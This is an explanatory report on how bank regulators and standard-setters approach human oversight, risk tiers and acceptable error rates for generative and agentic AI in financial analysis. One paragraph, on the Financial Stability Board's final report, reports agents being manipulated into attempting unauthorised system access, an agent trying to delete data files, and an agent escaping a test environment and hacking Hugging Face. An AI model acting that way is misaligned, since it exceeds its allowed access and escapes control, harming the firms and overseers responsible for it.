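On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use generative and agentic AI. It announced the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing an executive order from autumn 2026, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, though the term usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC's usage would cover an assistant that copies revenue figures from company filings.

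The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, but it does indicate what examiners may consider, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's article *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC describes most of the controls as things a bank "may" or "could" do, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong figure in a credit memo is therefore a credit or operational risk, and the bank can manage it as it manages others of that kind.

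The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The April guidance, however, excludes such rule-based software, so a bank that used only that definition to decide which systems need attention could miss one that moves money.

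Morrison Foerster lists four factors that may determine how closely people are involved: the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and the volume of work. The table applies them to three ways of using the operating margin from the earlier examples:

| Use of the margin | Consequences of an error | Autonomy | Reversibility | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
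| Analyst's internal draft | Small | Low | Easy to correct | Low |
| Credit memo for a large loan | Large | Low | Hard once the bank has paid | Low |
| Automatic refusal of small loans | Moderate for each borrower | High | Hard if the borrower never finds out | High |

The credit memo is the clearest case for having a person approve the output, because the potential loss is large and there are few memos to read. The automatic refusals are a harder case because there are so many. If a bank makes 2,000 such decisions a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take about 167 hours. But if 1% of the margins are wrong, up to 20 borrowers a day could get the wrong decision. The bank might reasonably have a person approve only the refusals close to the cut-off, where a small error in the margin changes the result, and check a sample of the others.

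The OCC's suggested approach to classifying risk has a weakness because it lets banks take into account how much human oversight a use already has. If a bank puts automatic refusals in a lower risk class because someone approves them, it may then give that person less time or do less testing. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything barely reduces the risk. A bank can avoid this problem by first classifying the use as if nobody reviewed the output, and then requiring evidence that the review works before it relaxes any other control.

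Morrison Foerster summarises the OCC's definition of human-on-the-loop as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. When a system releases answers that score above a confidence threshold, those answers have human oversight in the OCC's sense only if someone is watching them and can stop them.

Several other suggestions apply to financial analysis. A bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. For instance, it could allow figures from a drafting assistant in a memo but not directly in a lending rule. The bank may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. It may also borrow ideas from model risk management, adapting them to models that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating.

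The OCC used AI to help write the framework and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board offers a wider choice of controls. Its June 2026 consultation report listed six common forms of human oversight. The examples below apply them to financial analysis:

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
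| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A credit officer approves each memo |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | A verifier model alerts a reviewer to a doubtful claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | An analyst takes over answers with low confidence scores |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | A committee lets an agent read filings but not write to clients |
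| Kill switch | Stop the system or restrict what it does | Staff return to manual extraction after a faulty update |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against a result | A borrower challenges a refusal |

A firm can combine these forms, and a high-stakes use probably needs several. Contestability matters most to people outside the firm. If the system misreads a borrower's margin, an appeal could correct the decision, but a kill switch wouldn't help because nobody would have a reason to use it.

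The Board considers oversight meaningful only if the people responsible have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer with 30 minutes to check a memo with 300 claims cannot do it properly. A junior analyst may find an error but have no authority to delay the loan. If the firm pays reviewers for each memo they approve, they lose money by stopping to check the annual report.

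The June report therefore suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of oversight. Firms can record when people override the system, look for patterns and investigate reviewers who approve everything without changes. The Board would also assign monitoring to staff who did not design the system. For agents, it suggests listing the actions that are prohibited or need approval, and requiring one or two people to authorise transactions above a set value. A firm can also decide in advance when to change how it oversees a system. For example, it could return to approving each answer if a sample of released answers showed twice the usual error rate.

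The final report of October 2026 puts more weight on agents. In one of the report's cases, according to DIGIT, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The Express Tribune reports that a July incident also worried policymakers, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Board now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

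葉 (2026) reports in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, a Taiwanese news article that draws on an analysis by the law firm Skadden, that the Financial Stability Board's final report sets out four forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, AI-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The final report also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the powers and access its task requires. For example, an agent that compares operating margins has to read filings and run calculations, but it does not need to send emails or change the bank's records. Without those powers, its mistakes can do less damage before a person sees them.

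### How voluntary the Board's practices are

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary, and the Board describes them as a menu to choose from. They do not exempt firms from local law. But the Board's members include the authorities that supervise most large banks, and in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own controls with them.

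The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, welcomed the June report in its reply but did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive. The concern is reasonable. In one case study, a firm has a person review all output before it circulates, even internally. An examiner who treated that example as the standard could ask another firm to do the same for drafts in which errors would do little harm. But practices that examiners never asked about would probably have little effect on firms that wanted to save money on review.

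The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists replies from the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, insurers' groups, AI companies and individuals. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the practices "comprehensive in coverage" but wanted the FSB to acknowledge wider economic risks, such as AI investment crowding out other lending.

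Some of the officials behind the practices also favour light regulation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the Board committee to which the GFMA addressed its letter. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that she argued in a July speech for lighter regulation of low-risk AI. Randall's *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026) adds that she wanted regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions. However, size is not the same as risk, since a small bank that automatically refuses loans based on unchecked figures may do more harm per customer than a large one that uses AI only for drafts.

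### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and carries fines, but it does not cover most company analysis. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those that detect fraud, and systems that price life and health insurance for individuals. A system that calculates a public company's operating margin is not on the list, even if a bank relies on it for a €100 million loan.

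The boundary is less clear for small businesses. A sole trader is an individual, so a system that assesses one for a loan probably counts as high-risk. The same may be true of a system that scores the owner of a small company because the owner has guaranteed the company's loan. Systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task are exempt, which might cover software that copies figures from an applicant's tax return into a form. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them.

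The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It gives no number, but the provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions. In the earlier example of answers with 60 claims, a provider could truthfully describe the same system as 99.5% accurate by claim or 74% accurate by answer. A lender should therefore ask for both rates.

Under the Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require either of them to have a person approve every output. It does require two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications, so the drafters' decision not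 to require approval for credit was deliberate.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties to start. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but under most of them the person can still demand that a human intervene. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A lender therefore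 cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

For loans to companies, EU banks mainly have to follow general banking rules. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, a bank that uses automated models in credit decisions should also understand the models' data, assumptions, limitations and outputs. The guidelines cover both business and consumer loans. National supervisors must follow them or explain why they do not.

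### US broker-dealers

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves or their clients, face the clearest requirement for human approval. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, can fine a firm or bar an individual for breaking its rules. Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. An occasional wrong figure does not by itself break the rule, but a firm would struggle to defend a system in which nobody had checked for errors.

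Rule 2210 requires a qualified manager, called a registered principal, to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A communication counts as retail if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Suppose a language model drafts a note recommending a company's shares. A principal must approve the note before the firm sends it to 30 retail clients. If the firm sends it to only 20, it has to supervise such correspondence but doesn't have to approve each item in advance. The firm can also use a review procedure, instead of approving everything, for material that goes only to institutional investors.

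These thresholds are easy to apply because they depend on the audience, not the technology, but they are a poor measure of the possible loss. A wrong margin sent to one pension fund could cost far more than the same error sent to 30 people with small accounts. The rule makes more sense as protection for readers who are less able to check the figure.

FINRA's guidance on AI adds no new duties. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 annual oversight report, released in December 2025, suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and have people review outputs for errors. For AI agents, FINRA asks firms to consider where a human should be in the loop. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that firms use AI more than ever but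 that few have clear policies on human oversight.

### The UK and Singapore

The UK has no special AI law for finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the financial regulators for doing too little about AI, and a review of AI in retail finance followed in July, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026). In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which are meant to help firms apply the current rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, also has model risk principles for banks. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a system that writes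 credit memos, which the US guidance leaves out. UK data protection law lets firms automate most decisions that significantly affect individuals, but the individual can ask for a human to intervene.

Singapore relies on guidance too. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for firms that use AI and data analysis in decisions. In November 2025, it proposed broader guidelines that also cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply stricter controls to those with higher ratings. Rating reliance separately is useful because a model becomes more dangerous as people stop checking it. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS judges the firm's overall risk. Ho Hern Shin,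 a senior MAS official, led the Financial Stability Board's work on its AI practices, which may be why the board's approach and MAS's are similar.

### Whether a person should have to approve consequential outputs

Regulators disagree about how important human approval is. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance recommends that AI agents seek a person's approval in defined, risky situations, and FINRA already requires human approval for most retail communications. But Alexander reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Board itself considered it more important that someone stays accountable overall.

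The UK's senior managers regime makes a named executive responsible for each main area of a bank. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can take action against the executive responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The head of lending would therefore be accountable for an AI system that misreads margins, even if a junior employee approved every memo. This gives an executive who controls a budget a reason to improve the whole system.

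A rule that requires a person to approve every answer can also prevent firms from using a better review design. In the earlier comparison, having two people review the 300 least certain answers cost less and left fewer errors than having one person review all 1,000. The rule could also let a bank blame the last person who signed, and it could give firms false confidence, since experiments show that reviewers miss many errors.

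The main argument for approval is that it comes before the harm. Accountability works through the threat of later consequences, which cannot recover money that a failed borrower has already spent. It also depends on someone discovering the error. A bank investigates when a large loan goes bad, but when a misread margin leads to a refusal, the borrower may go elsewhere and the bank's records will show nothing unusual, so no executive is called to account. Approval also lets a loan officer use knowledge of the borrower that the system lacks.

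These arguments conflict less than they seem to. An executive who is accountable for lending still has to decide which outputs a person approves, and a rule that requires approval still leaves someone responsible for making sure the approvers do their job. Regulators mainly have to decide whether they or the firms choose which outputs need approval. A fixed rule is easy to examine and hard to evade, so it suits payments above a set value or research sent to the public. For most other financial analysis, which outputs need approval depends on error rates and losses that differ from firm to firm, and each firm knows its own better than a regulator does.

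Letting firms choose their safeguards is only as sound as the evidence behind their choices. A bank cannot show that it took reasonable steps if it has never measured how many errors reach its lending decisions, or if it requires human approval but has never tested its reviewers. In either case, an examiner could ask for a sample of model outputs that the bank has used, checked again by someone who did not approve them.

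## How firms and regulators set an acceptable error level

A firm that chooses its own safeguards must decide how many errors to accept, and regulators give it few numbers to use. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, the new US model risk guidance leaves out generative AI, and the Financial Stability Board leaves performance thresholds to firms. None of the three sets a maximum error rate for language models. Supervisors may have asked individual banks for one, but they usually keep their findings about a bank confidential.

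### Why a single limit is hard to write

Regulators set numerical error limits for some other models. Banks estimate value at risk, a trading loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank counts how often its losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days. Up to four such days are acceptable, five to nine can raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the model is faulty. The middle band exists because even a correct model would have five or more such days about 11% of the time.

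This limit works because everyone agrees on what counts as an error and the bank learns of each one the next day, but neither is true of a credit memo. A 1% limit could apply to claims or to whole memos, and it could count only false statements or also true ones that lack a source. In *AgenticFinBench*, GPT-6 Astra's claim-level error rate was 0.03% under the narrow definition and 16% when every unsupported claim counted, so whether it met a 1% limit would depend on the definition.

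The industry does not want a fixed error level either. GFMA (2026) asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its approach "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral". In the UK, the FCA uses examples to teach firms, drawing on its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI Lab, which includes a live testing programme.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The Financial Stability Board's June report suggests that firms set thresholds for each use, with three bands much like Basel's: acceptable results, results that need investigation and results that point to a serious problem. Accuracy is only one of the things to measure. The table applies the Board's main dimensions of performance to a system that reports operating margins:

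| Dimension | What the firm could test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many margins match the filings |
| Range of output | How widely repeated answers spread around 13.0% |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds for an industry the system has not met before |
| Stability | Whether the same question gets the same answer next week |
| Stress testing | How accuracy changes when pages are missing or figures restated |

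The Board generally prefers firms to set thresholds before they see any outputs. Suppose a bank decides to release margins without review only if a test on 500 filings finds at most two errors, and to withdraw the system if the test finds more than ten. The test finds four. If the bank had not set these thresholds beforehand, someone could easily argue that two of the four were only rounding differences and that the system was good enough.

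Even when the threshold is set in advance, an inadequate system can pass if the bank keeps testing new versions. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 12% chance of passing this test by luck. If the bank tests five such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%. The bank should therefore save a fresh set of filings to test the version it intends to use.

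Written analysis is harder to score because several answers may be acceptable and there may be no verified answer to compare them with. The Board suggests using subject experts from several disciplines as evaluators. Thresholds for agents are even harder to set in advance.

The threshold should also determine how a firm responds to test results. According to the Board, a firm may have to update, rebuild or retire a system that performs poorly, while mildly worrying results may call for more tests and closer monitoring. A firm can also restrict the system to lower-risk work or add human review, though the Board considers these measures often temporary. It wants firms to revisit the thresholds from time to time. The final report of October 2026 keeps performance management among its 12 practices, and the revisions DIGIT lists concern other subjects, such as agents and outside suppliers.

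### What 80% accuracy justifies

The acceptable error level depends on how a tool is used. At one medium-sized regional bank, a loan assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. The bank called it an "AI Approver Assistant", and its credit approvers rated most of the text as useful reference material. This suggests that people still made the lending decisions, although the Board does not say so outright.

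Suppose a credit proposal uses 30 extracted figures and each has an 80% chance of being right. The average proposal would contain six wrong figures. If errors were independent, only about one proposal in 800 would have none, and the four figures needed to calculate the change in operating margin would all be right only 41% of the time.

Six errors in 30 figures can still be acceptable in a first draft. An approver who spends two minutes checking each figure and five minutes correcting each wrong one needs an hour and a half, far less than the day or more that a proposal used to take. But this level of accuracy does not justify spot checks, because an approver who checked five figures at random would leave five of the six errors in place on average.

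The system may also be much better than this. If "over 80%" was the share of documents in which all 30 figures were right, fewer than 1% of the individual figures would be wrong. If the bank counted blank fields as errors, many of the failures would be obvious to an approver. A bank that wants to copy this example needs to know what the 80% measured and whether blank fields counted as errors.

The assistant also matched manual review in spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud "across all test cases", but the Board does not say how many cases there were. If there were 20, the assistant could have caught every problem in them and still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

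The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* reports a very similar result from trials organised by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks. Over 70% of the credit assessments that the AI wrote were valuable for reference. Both accounts may well describe the same bank, but they count different things. The Board refers to 70% of the content, so every draft might have had weak passages, whereas The Standard refers to over 70% of the assessments, so up to three in ten might have been of little use. Neither figure is an error rate, because a valuable paragraph can contain a wrong number.

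### Outputs in which no error is acceptable

A firm could decide to tolerate no errors in certain outputs. The case for this is strongest when nobody can undo an error or when an error breaks the law, as in a large payment or a published financial statement. An official tolerance of even 0.1% can also become an excuse for leaving known errors uncorrected.

The main objection to a zero-error standard is that no test can show an error rate of zero, and people make errors too. Taken literally, the standard would rule out every method, including the one the firm uses now.

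It makes more sense as a rule about how the firm produces the output. For a payment, ordinary software can copy the amount from an approved record, so no language model rewrites it. The record may still be wrong, but the firm has removed one source of error. The Financial Stability Board similarly advises that if extra controls cannot bring the risk of a hard-to-explain system within the firm's limits, the firm should consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

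A firm can also apply zero tolerance to errors it has already found. A bank may accept that some margins in its credit memos will be wrong, but still investigate and correct every error it finds.

### Doing as well as people

Another standard is the error rate of the people who do the work now. If analysts get 2% of margins wrong and a system gets 1% wrong, a bank that keeps using analysts will have twice as many errors. This is a strong argument for using the system when the bank has measured both rates on the same kind of work.

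Few firms will find that easy. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one, a bank needs about 2,300 cases each for the system and the analysts. It also has to choose the right analysts. In the European bank study described earlier, the first AI answers agreed with the reference slightly more often than analysts who worked from documents alone. By the parity standard, a bank could have released those AI answers unchecked, even though 41% of them disagreed with the reference. In Fin-RATE, human experts scored between 83% and 92%, and no bank that used them as the benchmark would have released GPT-5's answers unchecked.

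A fair comparison between an analyst and an AI system should include the checks on each one's work. Many banks, for example, already have a second person read an analyst's memo.

The main objection to parity is that equal error rates can cause unequal harm. If twenty analysts each misread a different table, their mistakes are unrelated, and a colleague who knows one of the companies may catch one. A model that misreads a common table layout makes the same mistake about every company that uses that layout. An analyst can also tell a colleague which figure seemed doubtful, whereas a model can flag doubtful figures only as well as its confidence score allows.

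In one of the Financial Stability Board's cases, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform, not just match, the existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, including on stability, and its training data turned out not to represent the data it would receive in use. Because the new model was also more complex and harder to assess, the bank postponed it and kept the old one. Although this was not a language model, the same reasoning applies to one. A new system whose failures are harder to detect should have to be clearly better than the system it replaces.

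### Limits by risk tier

A large firm may have hundreds of AI uses, too many to compare each one with human performance. It can sort them into tiers and set an error limit for each tier. The Financial Stability Board thinks important or high-risk uses may justify "a lower tolerance for errors". For example, a bank might accept wrong margins in 3% of internal drafts but only 0.3% of credit memos. It might also require a person to approve every automatic refusal close to the cut-off, whatever the error rate.

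The best argument for tiers is that they are practical. A project manager can look up the limit for a credit memo without estimating the cost of a bad loan, and an examiner can check whether the bank kept to it. Tiers also let a bank spend less on harmless uses. Campbell reported that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman favours this approach.

The main objection is that the numbers are arbitrary unless the firm can explain where they came from. Uses also move between tiers without anyone deciding they should. If an analyst pastes a margin from an internal draft into a credit memo, the memo contains a figure from a process with ten times the error rate the bank allows for memos. The manager who wants to launch a system also has a reason to argue for the lower tier.

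The Board's suggestions deal with part of this. It suggests that firms repeat their assessments at regular intervals and when they decide to use a system more widely. It also suggests assessing the risk both before any controls (inherent risk) and with the controls in place (residual risk). Comparing the two would show how far a low rating depends on a reviewer.

### The 5% rule in accounting

Accountants have long had to decide how large an error can be before it matters. A common rule of thumb treats a misstatement of less than 5% of profit as immaterial. If a company earns $300 million before tax, an error below $15 million would count as immaterial.

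In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted this 5% rule as a first step but wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a small error can meet that test. The bulletin's examples include errors that hide a change in a trend, turn a loss into a profit, conceal a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or affect whether a company has complied with its loan terms.

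Suppose the company in the earlier examples reports operating income of $312 million but actually earned $306 million. The $6 million error is only 2% of its pre-tax profit, but it raises the reported operating margin from 12.75% to 13.0%. If the company has promised its lenders an operating margin of at least 12.8%, the error hides the fact that it has broken that promise.

The bulletin concerns companies' financial statements, not credit memos, and it gives the staff's view rather than a formal SEC rule. Its reasoning is still useful for judging small mistakes by a language model. If a company's margin rose from 12.5% last year to 13.0% this year and the system reports this year's margin as 12.5%, the figure is less than 4% off, but the error hides the entire improvement.

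The 5% rule applies to the size of an error, not to how often errors occur. If 5% of a system's figures are wrong, each of those could be wrong by any amount. Under the bulletin, companies should also consider misstatements both separately and together, since several small ones can add up to a material one. A bank could assess the wrong figures it finds in a memo the same way.

### Weighing the cost of review

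The last approach is the cost comparison introduced at the start, here with *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* for the share of those that the reviewer detects. As before, *L* is the average loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of a review. The expected cost per output is *pL* without a review and *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* with one, so the review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

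The break-even error rate is therefore *c*/(*dL*). If a reviewer detects 70% of errors, an error costs $20,000 and a review costs $40, the break-even rate is 40/14,000, or about 0.29%. Above that rate the firm should review each output, and below it the firm can release them. The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the loss. The last column gives the number of cases without an error that the firm would need to show, with 95% confidence, that its system is below that rate:

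| Average loss from an error | Break-even error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 11.4% | 25 |
| $2,000 | 2.9% | About 100 |
| $20,000 | 0.29% | About 1,050 |
| $200,000 | 0.029% | About 10,500 |
| $2 million | 0.0029% | About 105,000 |

The strongest argument for this rule is that a firm must state its assumptions. A manager who wants to drop the review has to name a loss and an error rate, and others can challenge both. The rule also helps a firm see when testing whether it can drop the review is not worthwhile. If errors cost $2 million, checking 105,000 test cases at $40 each would cost $4.2 million. The same money would pay for a bank that writes 2,000 such memos a year to review every one for about 50 years.

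Reviewers' mistakes raise the break-even rate a little. If reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of correct outputs, and each such change costs $2,000, the average cost of a review rises by about $10. The break-even rate in the $20,000 example then rises from 0.29% to about 0.36%.

### Where the cost rule fails

The main objection to the rule is that a single average loss leaves out much of what firms and their customers care about.

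**Rare large losses.** An average loss of $20,000 per error could mean that every error costs $20,000, or that one error in 5,000 costs $100 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats these cases alike, although the second could ruin a small bank. If 0.2% of the bank's outputs are wrong, it should expect one $100 million loss in every 2.5 million outputs, so its records would probably contain none and *L* would appear to be zero. A bank can guard against such losses by requiring approval for any output used for a loan above a set size, whatever the measured error rate.

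**Harm to other people.** Suppose a misread margin leads a bank to refuse a sound borrower. The bank loses $3,000 in profit on the loan, and the borrower loses $60,000 because it cannot buy a machine it needs. If the bank counted only its own loss, it would review decisions when more than 1.9% of them were wrong. Including the borrower's loss would lower that threshold to 0.09%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bank therefore saves money by dropping the review, even though the review would save the bank and the borrower together much more than it costs.

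A firm has to meet its legal duties first and apply the cost rule only to the choices that remain. A US broker-dealer, for example, needs a principal's approval for a research note that goes to 30 retail clients, even if only one note in 100,000 contains an error. A bank also cannot include a fine in *L* and break the law whenever that is cheaper.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 outputs a month and is nearly always right, but once in 50 months a faulty update repeats an error in 1,000 of them. The average error rate is 0.2%, below the break-even rate of 0.29%, so under the rule the firm would not review the outputs, even though the errors in that one month would cost $20 million.

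The rule fails here because it values each review separately, even though a reviewer who finds one of the 1,000 errors can stop the whole batch. If staff check 50 random outputs each month before the batch goes out, they have about a 97% chance of catching at least one error in the bad month. These checks cost $2,000 a month, or $100,000 over the 50 months. A firm may therefore have good reason to review some outputs even if it has good reason not to review them all.

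### What firms disclose about their decisions

Accounts of AI in finance tend to report how much time a system saves, but not the error rate at which the firm would stop using it. The Financial Stability Board describes unnamed firms using AI for credit proposals, insurance assessments and client proposals. All of these cases report faster work, but none gives an error threshold for release.

According to OpenAI, which supplied GPT-4 to Morgan Stanley, financial advisers and prompt engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the bank ran a set of sample questions every day to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's account does not include a pass mark. The bank's Debrief tool, introduced in 2024, drafts a follow-up email after a client meeting, but the adviser edits it and decides whether to send it.

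Researchers at OCBC, a Singapore bank, published tests of how many document fields a system could release at error rates of 5% and 10%. Those rates were targets for an experiment and do not show what error rate the bank accepts in its daily work.

JPMorgan Chase limited its staff's use of ChatGPT in early 2023 under its normal controls on outside software, not because of a measured error rate. It later gave employees access to language models through its own system, LLM Suite. The large rating agencies Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch assign credit ratings through committees of analysts, a practice much older than language models. A model can help prepare the material, but greater accuracy alone would not remove the committee's vote.

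HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes how banks tested models in Hong Kong's trials, which covered 15 uses by 10 banks, chosen from over 40 proposals. The banks typically used 70% or 80% of their data to train a model and 10% or 20% to compare versions, and held back the last 10% for a final test. Holding back test data is good practice, but the test can be small. A bank with 2,000 labelled documents would have 200 for the final test, and even a perfect result would show only that the error rate was below about 1.5%. To show a rate below 0.29%, it would need about 10,500 labelled documents in all. A bank that uses a ready-made model without training it could put nearly all its labelled documents into the test.

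Some systems in the trials sorted cases into categories, such as the HKMA's examples of "Flagged for Review" and "Clear". If nobody reviews the "Clear" cases, the instructions that define this category are in effect the bank's release policy and should require the same approval as a numerical threshold.

The Standard reports that 86% of users in the Hong Kong trials rated the AI favourably. A bank should not use such a rating to decide whether to release a system, since users can like a system without noticing its errors. A second round of trials, with 27 uses of AI at 20 banks, is meant to develop ways for one AI system to control the risks of another.

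Firms often approve a system for release in stages. The Financial Stability Board describes supervised experiments and pilots before full use. Some large international banks keep a central inventory that records each system's purpose, risk rating and approvals, while some banks with fewer AI systems use a spreadsheet. Banks with more experience of agents may "certify" an agent for a defined set of tasks, so that other teams can reuse it within those limits. An agent certified to extract margins from annual reports, for example, would need a new review before it could decide on loans.

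The Board's list of what a firm can document includes approved and prohibited uses, known limitations, test results and the people responsible, but not the threshold that the results had to meet. A bank would do well to record that threshold too, along with the date it was set. Otherwise, an examiner who later finds a test with four errors in 500 filings cannot tell whether the system passed or the bank changed the threshold afterwards.
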